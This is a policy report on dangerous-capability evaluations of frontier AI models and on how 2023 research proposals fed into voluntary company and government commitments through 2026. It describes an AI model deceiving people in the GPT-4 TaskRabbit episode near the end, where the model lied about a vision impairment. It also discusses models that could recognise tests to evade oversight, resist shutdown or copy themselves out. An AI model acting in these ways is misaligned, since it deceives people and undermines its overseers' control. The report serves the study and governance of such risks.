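# Proposals to evaluate AI models for extreme risks and their echo in voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

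## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and which commitments are compared?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping a person build a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. Developers run these tests on their frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Outside groups and government institutes run them too. The tests are needed because developers do not fully control what a model learns. A company that trains a model to be a good programming assistant may also make it able to find and exploit flaws in other people's software, and no one will know this without testing the model.

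In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should run these tests throughout a model's development and use the results in decisions about training, release and security. Its 21 co-authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and policy institutes. The paper defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. Two months later, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test for some of the same dangers. Further promises and statements followed at summits in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

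### Evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming and risk assessments

Shevlane and colleagues use "evaluation" for any empirical assessment of a model's properties, including tests for gender bias or truthfulness as well as tests for danger. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that different people can run it on different models and compare the results. Red-teaming has no fixed tasks. Testers act as adversaries and look for ways to make the model fail or cause harm. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of safety practices, makes roughly the same distinction. It describes benchmarking as a source of measurements that others can easily replicate, and red-teaming as a way to learn how an attacker could compromise or misuse a system. Benchmarks miss whatever their makers did not think of, and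 red-team findings are hard to compare across models.

A risk assessment is a judgement based only partly on test results. The UK government lists other inputs, including the record of earlier models, the views of outside experts and audits of the training data. It also recommends weighing the model's potential benefits.

Actual usage is looser than these definitions. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of the July 2023 commitments, the companies promise "red-teaming" and then list capabilities that a benchmark could measure just as well. The same text treats red-teaming as one form of "model safety and capability evaluations". A proposal to evaluate models for biological risks and a promise to red-team them for those risks may therefore refer to much the same testing.

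### From a task to a decision

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a simple example of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Code World Model is a relatively small model that writes and reasons about computer code. Before releasing it, Meta wanted to know, among other things, whether it could give meaningful help with cyberattacks.

One of the tests was Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking exercises from past professional-level competitions. To complete an exercise, the model has to find a weakness in a system and exploit it. Meta gave the model a command line and Python, allowed ten attempts of 15 minutes each per exercise, and counted an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. Meta chose this generous rule because a real attacker can also try more than once.

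Code World Model solved 10 of the 40, or 25%. For comparison, Meta ran the same test on three models that anyone could already download, which solved 7, 10 and 11. The four models also performed similarly on other tests. None fully broke into any of ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a site where people train in hacking. Of 12 exploitation exercises that Meta wrote, Code World Model solved one and the others each solved one or two.

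Meta meant the hacking tests to show whether a model has the skills needed for two of the catastrophic outcomes described in its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds. One is a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. The other is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical, previously unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them. Because the model did no better than others already available, Meta rated the risk as "moderate" and concluded that a release was unlikely to add meaningfully to it. Tests of biological and chemical knowledge led to a similar conclusion. Meta decided to publish the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, for anyone to download.

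The same 25% score could support a different decision under another threshold and decision rule. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must act. A decision rule states what the developer will do if a test gives a certain result. Meta based its decision on uplift, the extra ability that a model gives a person over what they could do with other tools, in this case rival models. A developer that cared about absolute skill would have needed a different threshold and a decision rule to go with it.

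A model's score may understate its capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Ten solved exercises show that the model can solve those ten, but the thirty failures are weaker evidence of what it can't do, because better instructions or tools might have turned some of them into successes. Evaluators therefore try to get the best performance they can from a model. Meta tried a range of instructions and reported the highest result, but it did not retrain the model to remove its safety training, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta acknowledges this gap, which seems fairly serious for a model whose weights anybody can download and modify.

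### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues call a test of harmful propensities an alignment evaluation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills that is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has a low tendency to manipulate. The paper also reports an experiment on four propensities, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of offering opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in performance.

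That finding complicates capability tests, because a model can score low by not attempting a task it could do. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model included for comparison, described a general strategy for some hacking exercises without carrying out the steps. Meta suspects that this contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest exercises. Whether a model is unable to do a task or just doesn't attempt it matters a good deal for misuse, because a determined user may be able to trick or train the model into attempting it.

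Alignment evaluations are probably harder to build than capability evaluations. A capability test can succeed by finding one clear case of dangerous behaviour, whereas confidence that a model will behave well requires evidence from a very wide range of situations. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. Meta described its propensity test as preliminary. In it, Code World Model showed undesirable tendencies about as often as most of the open models, and gpt-oss-120b showed them substantially less often.

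Official texts do not always distinguish capabilities from propensities. The UK government's survey recommends testing for "controllability issues", which it defines as propensities, but its example is autonomous replication, which it defines as a set of capabilities.

### Before, during and after training

Before training a model, developers can test earlier or smaller models to try to forecast what the planned one will be able to do. The forecast may affect whether they begin training and at what scale. During training, they can test saved copies of the model at intervals and pause or change the method if a result is worrying.

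The most extensive testing comes between training and release, when the developer can still decide who gets access to the model and with what safeguards. Outside evaluators usually matter most at this stage. Testing should continue after release, because users discover new ways of prompting the model and developers update it or connect it to new tools, such as internet access. A bad result after release can lead a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

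A model can pose risks before its public release. Companies may use their models internally first, and Shevlane and colleagues thought that this use could require its own testing. The UK government noted that a dangerous model can also do harm without being released, if someone steals or leaks it. Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The tests before Code World Model's release were therefore the last ones whose results could have led Meta to withhold it.

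### The texts

Only two of the texts are promises by companies. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), from the law firm Jones Day, describes them as non-binding. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

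All seven companies and nine others signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on "severe risks", which the commitments do not define. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. All twelve are among the twenty signatories, and the commitments set no penalty for the other eight.

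Two more of the texts are agreements among governments alone. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has the backing of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and of the European Union; New Zealand joined in 2024. In it, they resolved to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI and encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure harmful capabilities. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) came from ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU. Its typical verbs are "recognize" and "plan to". China took part in the Seoul discussions but is not on the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

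The chair's statement from Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is harder to classify. It is the host's record of a meeting between leading AI companies and a smaller group of governments, without China. In a press release of the same day, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement". In the milder wording of the statement, participants "acknowledged" that developers should assess new models before and after deployment, and governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". In the press release, the German government said it was taking notice of the UK's new AI Safety Institute and looked forward to exploring cooperation.

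The UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* a few days before the Bletchley summit as a guide to the safety policies it had asked companies to publish. Nobody signed the document, which the government called a "menu" and said nobody was required to enact as policy. The government also warned that some of the practices might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

| Text | Date | Issued by | Signed or agreed by | Legal status |
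|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI Commitments | 21 July 2023 | White House | 7 companies at first | Voluntary promises by companies |
| *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | 27 October 2023 | UK government | Nobody | Menu of practices |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | UK government, as summit host | 28 countries and the EU at first | Statement by governments, with no legal duties |
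| Chair's statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | UK government, as chair | 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies, as participants | Record of a meeting, with no legal duties |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | UK and Republic of Korea governments | 16 companies at first, 20 from February 2025 | Voluntary promises by companies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU | Statement by governments, with no legal duties |

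How much a resemblance to the 2023 proposal matters depends on the status of the document in which it appears. If only the ministers name a danger, no company has promised to test for it, and nobody has committed to a demanding practice that appears only in the menu. Even the companies' promises have no legal force of their own. Voluntary arrangements were still the norm in early 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

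The texts also differ on when testing should happen. The White House commitments require red-teaming for major public releases and do not mention testing before or during training. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Only the UK's menu covers testing at every stage, much as Shevlane and colleagues had done.

The remaining questions are whether the dangers that researchers wanted developers to test for in 2023 reappeared in later promises and statements, and whether those also included the rule that test results should govern decisions. Without that rule, a company could keep its promise to test a model, find something alarming and release it anyway.

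## What did the 2023 papers say should follow from an evaluation result?

Shevlane and colleagues proposed that a sufficiently worrying test result should be a reason for a developer to delay or pause training a model, withhold it, or release it with stronger safeguards. They did not say how bad a result had to be, and they mostly left the decision with the developer. Two other works from 2023 went further. One was a survey of experts on whether companies should pause development after finding dangerous capabilities. The other, a later white paper on regulation, matched levels of risk to release decisions and proposed that governments enforce them. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, helped lead both.

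### What the evaluations should look for

The definition of extreme risk covers damage measured in deaths and dollars, and also political disruption, which is vaguer. Shevlane and colleagues gave three examples of such disruption: a war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments and other human-led organisations. People can usually agree on whether a war has broken out, but they would probably not agree on whether public discourse had eroded enough to count, or on how much of the erosion an AI model had caused.

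The proposal covers harm from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model uses its capabilities harmfully although nobody intended it to. It excludes structural risks, which arise from the way AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. It also excludes cases in which a model does an important job badly, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness are better suited to those. Very few evaluations addressed harm on an extreme scale, although 36% of AI researchers in a 2022 survey cited in the proposal thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

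They listed nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test for, and did not claim that the list was complete.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in hardware, software or data; pursue a goal inside a network while evading detection; plant subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, predict their effect, remember what to withhold, and pass as a human |
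| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and talk them into things they would not otherwise do, including unethical acts |
| Political strategy | Do the planning and social modelning needed to gain and use political influence among many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Get access to existing weapons, help to build new ones such as a bioweapon, or contribute to discoveries that make new kinds possible |
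| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles, in unfamiliar settings and without much trial and error |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks, or greatly speed up the people who do so |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and real use apart, and know facts about itself, such as who trained it and where its servers are |
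| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, buy computing power with it, and copy out its own code and weights |

Most of these capabilities help someone threaten security or gain influence. Situational awareness is on the list mainly because it would help a misaligned model evade oversight. A model that can recognise a test can behave well until the test is over. The paper leaves out generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet, but acknowledges that these could matter too.

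Companies also want to sell several of the nine capabilities. Long-horizon planning makes a model a better assistant, and skill at AI development makes it valuable to the company that built it, so a developer could hardly treat any one capability as a reason to stop. Shevlane and colleagues were more worried about combinations, and called for research into which ones would be most dangerous. The model would not need every capability in a combination itself, because a user might supply a missing skill, or the model might hire crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online for pay) or call on another AI system. For example, a model that can design a pathogen but cannot make one is still dangerous if its user has a laboratory.

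### The rule of thumb

The proposal's one general rule for judging results is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it, that it is misaligned, or both. A developer who follows this rule can't argue at this stage that its customers are trustworthy or that the model seems well behaved.

The rule does not forbid release. To release a highly dangerous model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model will behave as intended. In a blog post for Google DeepMind, Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, described this as demonstrating "an unusually high standard of safety". The alignment evaluations should check, among other things, whether the model:

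- pursues long-term goals in the real world that differ from those its developer or user gave it;
- seeks power;
- resists shutdown;
- can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against human interests;
- resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities.

Of these behaviours, only resistance to malicious users is a good sign. Any of the others is a reason for the developer to be concerned, even if no one tries to misuse the model.

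This arrangement depends heavily on alignment evaluations, which the authors expected to be the hardest kind to build. They hoped for a process that could establish "with high confidence" that even a very capable model was not dangerously misaligned, and they suggested several steps toward one. Researchers could use AI systems to write tests for a much wider range of situations. They could also set traps that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave, or study its internal workings to see whether it has the intended goals. These ideas did not amount to a finished method in 2023, so the rule, read strictly, would have kept every highly dangerous model off the market until someone found one. The authors did not draw that conclusion, and the rest of their proposal is less strict.

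### From a result to a decision

The proposed workflow attaches a decision to each stage of testing. Before training, a company's researchers look in earlier and smaller models for unwanted behaviour that gets worse as models grow. Their forecast for the planned model goes into a training risk assessment, which helps the company decide whether to go ahead with training.

If the results are worrying, the company can study why the capability or misalignment appeared. It can also change the training data, the training tasks, the model's design or the alignment techniques, or train a smaller or weaker model than it had planned. Shevlane and colleagues warned against changes that only improve the model's scores on the available tests, because the underlying problem would remain.

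Pausing a training run is expensive, and the authors suggested ways to reduce the cost. Companies could have other projects ready to use the idle computers. They should also avoid firm promises to customers or investors that a model will come out on a certain date, because a company that has announced a launch has a strong reason to find its test results acceptable.

Before release, the company would carry out a deployment risk assessment to decide whether to release the model and what safeguards it needs. An industry standard or a regulation could set a minimum time for this testing, including the time that outsiders have with the model. The company would then release the model gradually, first to a few users and then to more as evidence of its safety builds up. According to the paper, even a small, restricted release could pose an extreme risk if the model is capable enough and badly enough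 aligned.

After release, the company designs new evaluations for any surprising behaviour, and a large update might go through the whole process again. The paper's ideal is a continuous review that can restrict or end the deployment at any time. If a release turns out to have been recognisably unsafe, outside auditors could examine how the company approved it. The company also uses what it learns in the risk assessment for its next model.

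### Who runs the tests and who learns the results

The developer's own staff and external researchers are two of the three sources of evaluations in this workflow. The staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get, so Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for internal testing. They suggested that a company could set up a safety evaluation team that is independent of the people building the model and reports directly to company leaders. External researchers would probably use an interface that lets them send the model inputs without having a copy of it, and they could explore the model freely or test particular properties.

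Independent auditors would judge, or help judge, whether the company should release a model or train a new one. They would be the only outsiders with a formal say, at least until regulators took up the role. Few such auditors existed in 2023. One of them, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed using evaluation results to inform training decisions, deployment decisions, transparency and security. For transparency, it recommended that developers consider ways of reporting results to people outside the company. A report of an alarming result could warn other developers away from a dangerous way of training, and regulators might eventually keep a list of high-risk or banned methods. Before a release, a company could share its risk assessment with auditors, regulators or the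 public, along with its reasons for thinking the release safe. It could also publish findings for other scientists to build on, and show policymakers and its own leadership what a model can do. The paper also warned that sharing some results could help attackers or spur competitors to move faster.

Security matters even for a model that a company withholds, because someone could steal it. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" called on developers to guard against their own staff and contractors, outsiders including hostile states, and the model itself. It proposed tight limits on the model's access to networks and tools, constant monitoring with the help of other AI systems, and the ability to cut the model off quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. It also proposed requiring at least two people to authorise any change to the systems the model runs on.

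### How binding was a bad result?

The clearest statement about consequences came from Shevlane and colleagues, who wrote that "sufficiently concerning" results "should warrant" delaying a planned training run or pausing one already under way. They did not say who decides whether a result is concerning enough, and they did not mention cancelling a run. Of the responses they suggested, training a weaker model instead comes closest to giving up the original plan. Waiting does not by itself remove a dangerous capability, so a delay is useful only if the developer uses it to fix the problem or build better safeguards.

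The wording on decisions in general is looser. Evaluation results feed into risk assessments, which "inform (or bind)" important decisions about training, deployment and security. Only a binding assessment can stop a release, and the authors did not choose between the two verbs. For alarming results before a release, they wrote that "one possibility is to recommend against deployment", but they did not say who would have to accept the recommendation.

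Summaries of the proposal have tended to keep the weaker verb, "inform". In the blog post, Shevlane wrote that results "can then inform risk assessments", and did not mention binding anyone. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents for harmful behaviour, likewise describes the proposal as using evaluations to "inform" decisions about building more powerful models.

The proposal also sets no numerical threshold for any of its nine capabilities, so it lacks both parts of a decision rule: a defined result and a fixed response. It does anticipate that thresholds will exist one day. It calls for tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that developers can see a capability approaching a possible danger level, and suggests that rival companies might tell each other when a model has passed a threshold. The definition of extreme risk includes figures for deaths and dollars, but these measure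 the harm, not the test score at which a developer should start to worry. With so few tests in existence, any threshold would have been close to a guess.

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that frontier developers should set their own internal policies for running evaluations, reporting the results and "responding appropriately" to them. They also wanted developers to invest in research on evaluations, give outside researchers access to their models, and help to educate policymakers.

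The proposal's suggestions to policymakers go further. Governments could track dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, and set up a formal process for reporting the results of extreme-risk evaluations. They could fund outside evaluators and bring them together with developers and officials. They could require external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems, covering both the models and the developers' risk assessments. They could also build extreme-risk evaluations into the regulation of deployment and make clear that "models posing extreme risks should not be deployed". That last suggestion is the closest the proposal comes to a firm ban, and only a government could impose it. The proposal also describes "mature governance regimes" in which a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before a risky training run. No such regime existed in 2023, and all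 of these suggestions are worded as things that "could" happen.

### What the surveyed experts agreed on

In the weeks before the proposal appeared, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts what leading AI companies should do. They called these companies "AGI labs" because some of them aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 experts from the companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied, including 25 who worked at AI companies. The respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

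On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement. The five below bear most directly on evaluations and on who acts on them.

| Companies should ... | Agreed, strongly or somewhat | Agreed strongly | Mean, company staff | Mean, academia | Mean, civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 86.3% | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| commission outside audits of powerful models before deployment | 98.0% | 84.3% | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
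| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 74.5% | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| register large training runs with a government body | 78.4% | 37.3% | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| notify a government body before deploying powerful models | 72.5% | 25.5% | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

All but one respondent agreed that companies should run dangerous-capability evaluations, and the other answered "I don't know". Support for pausing was also very high. Company staff supported it less than the other respondents did, although across the whole survey they agreed with the proposed practices more than academics or people in civil society did. They were also less supportive of telling governments about training runs and releases. The groups were small and none of these differences on single statements was statistically significant, so they only hint that company staff were less enthusiastic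 about practices that would slow their companies down or reduce their control.

The agreement is less informative than the percentages suggest, because people who disagree about which capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous" can all agree that a company should pause when it finds them. Schuett and colleagues suspected that this abstract wording increased agreement, but they saw that as an advantage because it gave later work on the details a shared starting point. They acknowledged that it was still unclear what exactly companies should do when they detect a dangerous capability, and whether they could coordinate a pause.

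The sample leaned heavily towards people who already worked on these questions, and the survey's authors said it was probably biased towards experts they knew. It also overlapped with the group behind the evaluation proposal. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, seven, including Shevlane, are among the proposal's 21 authors, and two more of those authors helped to run the survey. The survey is good evidence that specialists in AI safety and governance wanted dangerous-capability evaluations in the spring of 2023. It is much weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general thought, and it isn't a fully independent endorsement of the proposal.

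Under the survey's statements, decisions stayed with the companies, which would commission the auditors and do the pausing themselves. Under the statements about governments, companies would only notify or register, without having to wait for permission. Some participants wanted more. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during the survey, a central theme was the need for enforcement, for example by a third party that checks whether companies follow the agreed practices. One respondent proposed that companies should have controls to stop any single person or group from deploying an advanced system that the company's own review had found potentially harmful or illegal. Another wanted companies to set "red lines" in advance.

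### Frontier AI Regulation

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave governments a much larger role. They thought industry self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to be enough. They note that the white paper's 24 listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

"Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons why frontier models need their own rules. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, it is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is widely available, and a model can spread quickly through theft or open release, beyond the reach of any safeguard. The paper therefore recommended that developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends, and have outside experts scrutinize it.

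The executive summary says that the results of risk assessments "should determine" whether and how a developer deploys a model, which is stronger than anything in the evaluation proposal. The detailed section on deployment is weaker, saying that the model's risk profile "should inform" the decision. But it also calls for clear protocols that connect each level of risk to particular rules, and gives an example with four levels.

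| Assessed risk to public safety | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Nothing extra under frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a human, but has no new insights | Limit the transfer of the model's weights to high-risk parties and watch closely for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months |
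| Some severe risks, but also some safe uses | An assistant that can help to create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Use the best available safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on retraining and bans on some uses, and test how reliable they are |
| Severe risks that the developer can't reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | Do not deploy the model; protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

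This comes much closer to a decision rule, because each level has its own response and the highest level rules out deployment. Assigning a level still depends on judgement, because Anderljung and colleagues did not say what test result would move a model from one level to the next, or how much confidence in a safeguard is enough. They suggested one number, an exemption for models trained with less than roughly 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but it would determine which models the rules cover, regardless of how they perform on tests.

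Anderljung and colleagues consider a capability dangerous only if it gives people significant uplift towards causing harm. The rule of thumb in Shevlane and colleagues' earlier proposal doesn't compare what people could do with and without the model, so the two papers could lead to opposite conclusions from the same test result. Meta's reasoning about Code World Model fits Anderljung and colleagues' definition better.

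Anderljung and colleagues described several ways for a government to enforce the rules. A supervisory authority could inspect companies, publicise violations, impose fines and, in the worst cases, bar a company from the market. A stricter system would require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. Under licensing, a developer could no longer overrule a bad evaluation result on its own. Governments could also license development, as the United States does when it certifies experimental aircraft for test flights. They thought this might be necessary because someone could steal a model before its release, and because companies often use new models internally first.

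The white paper says licences would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. It takes the view that no existing general-purpose model had reached that point, and warns that acting too early could burden developers and fix immature standards in place. It leaves the strictest measures for later and does not say exactly what would trigger them.

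### Objections at the time

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, reviewed a draft of the white paper and expanded his review into an essay against it, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Among other things, he warned that exciting science-fiction scenarios could distract people from immediate harms. He quoted Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the design behind most large language models, who called it "absurd" to spend all our time debating human extinction. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a more pointed version of the complaint. In the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, West observed that when OpenAI calls for regulation, it tends to ask for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which leaves out everything the company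 already sells.

Both groups had anticipated this criticism. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that rules for frontier models would complement those efforts. They also thought developers of ordinary models should adopt versions of the same safety standards. Shevlane and colleagues presented extreme-risk tests as an addition to existing tests for bias, toxicity and other familiar problems. Neither group wanted present harms ignored, but that does not settle the critics' real worry, which was whether politicians with limited time would attend to both present and extreme risks. West's description does fit the licensing proposal, which Anderljung and colleagues said was not meant for the models of 2023.

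Howard's main objection was that safety rules would concentrate power in a few large companies. Howard argued that no one can guarantee that people will use a general-purpose model only for good, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. Rules that demand such a guarantee would therefore keep full models inside those companies and leave everyone else with a restricted service. If AI becomes as powerful as the authors fear, the companies could become more powerful than any state, and others would have a strong reason to steal their models. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses, protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and support models that anyone can download and study.

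The white paper lists the centralisation of power among the possible side effects of licensing and proposes remedies, including powers to stop abuses of market dominance and public support for access to low-risk systems. Howard's claim that it fails to address this problem is therefore too strong. But the discussion takes up only a few lines, and wider access to low-risk systems would do nothing about the gap between those who hold the most powerful models and those who don't.

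The two sides also disagreed about whether development can be dangerous in itself. Howard argued that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it, so governments should regulate use. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to theft, leaks and internal use before release, and wanted to regulate development only where the possible harm is so serious that remedies after the fact would come too late. Their argument seems stronger here, because liability can deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose but does little to deter someone trying to start a pandemic. The objection about power is harder to answer, though it applies much more to licences and restricted access than to evaluations, since a developer can test a model, find it harmless and still publish its weights.

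Other critics doubted that companies should be judging their own products. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who works on AI ethics, compared it to "asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change" in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators* (2023). Chowdhury argued that companies should take part in a governance body, but that the body must be independent of them. In August 2023 three civil-society groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published the "Zero Trust AI Governance" framework. West said in Accountable Tech's announcement that voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable regulation. Ben Winters of EPIC told CyberScoop that the framework was meant to reverse the premise that companies can and should be trusted to regulate themselves.

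These critics were attacking self-regulation in general, and the 2023 papers support much of their criticism. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested mandatory audits, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted penalties and possibly licences. The white paper also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. It proposes guarding against this with independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and waiting periods before regulators can work for the companies they oversaw.

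The disagreement was partly about timing. The civil-society groups wanted enforceable rules right away, while in the papers, companies would begin voluntarily and governments would follow as the tests and standards improved. Until governments acted, a company would run its own evaluations, decide whether the results were concerning enough to need a response, and choose that response.

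## Why were biological, cyber and autonomy risks singled out?

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-proliferation became leading subjects of dangerous-capability evaluation because each could plausibly lead to harm on an extreme scale and each breaks down into tasks that a tester can set and score. Governments had also long treated biological weapons and cyberattacks as matters of national security. The three risks drew this attention even though AI models were not very good at any of them at the time. OpenAI and outside experts tested GPT-4 for all three before its release in March 2023, and the results were mostly reassuring.

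### The tests on GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe early versions of GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists twelve kinds of risk that OpenAI explored. They include weapons, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors", but also false statements, privacy, disinformation and economic effects. OpenAI looked for experts in fields where earlier language models had shown risks or where users were becoming more interested in the technology. It acknowledged that its way of finding them probably favoured "the kinds of risks that are top of mind" in universities and AI companies.

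The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested GPT-4 for self-proliferation. Its staff connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether such a system, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. They also tried separate tasks:

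- a phishing attack on a particular person;
- installing a freely available language model on another server;
- drawing up a sensible overall plan;
- hiding its traces on the server it was using;
- hiring people through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to do simple things for it.

GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In the test that became famous, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), however, a person had suggested and facilitated the model's actions. The episode shows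 that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie when it needed one, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could have planned and run the scheme by itself.

ARC's negative result was also weaker than it looked because its staff could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks they were testing). They also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that these abilities could not be judged reliably until ARC had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning, neither of which had happened when the model went on sale.

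OpenAI hired outside cybersecurity specialists to test GPT-4. The model could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough, but it was poor at building working attacks on them. It could write realistic phishing emails for someone who had background knowledge about the target, but it struggled to identify targets. OpenAI concluded that the model did not improve on existing tools for exploiting vulnerabilities or moving through a network.

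Red-teamers testing GPT-4 on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons put the same questions to the model and to search engines. They found that GPT-4 saved time, in some cases several hours, without a loss of accuracy. But many of its answers were too vague to use or contained errors, especially the longer ones. The red-teamers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to develop such weapons.

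One red-teamer also tested GPT-4 with other software, including tools for searching the chemical literature and checking what suppliers sell. Starting from a leukaemia drug, chosen because it was benign, the system found alternative compounds that were for sale. The red-teamer ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. OpenAI could not tell why. The demonstration did not involve any dangerous compounds, but OpenAI warned that someone could use the same approach to look for alternatives to them.

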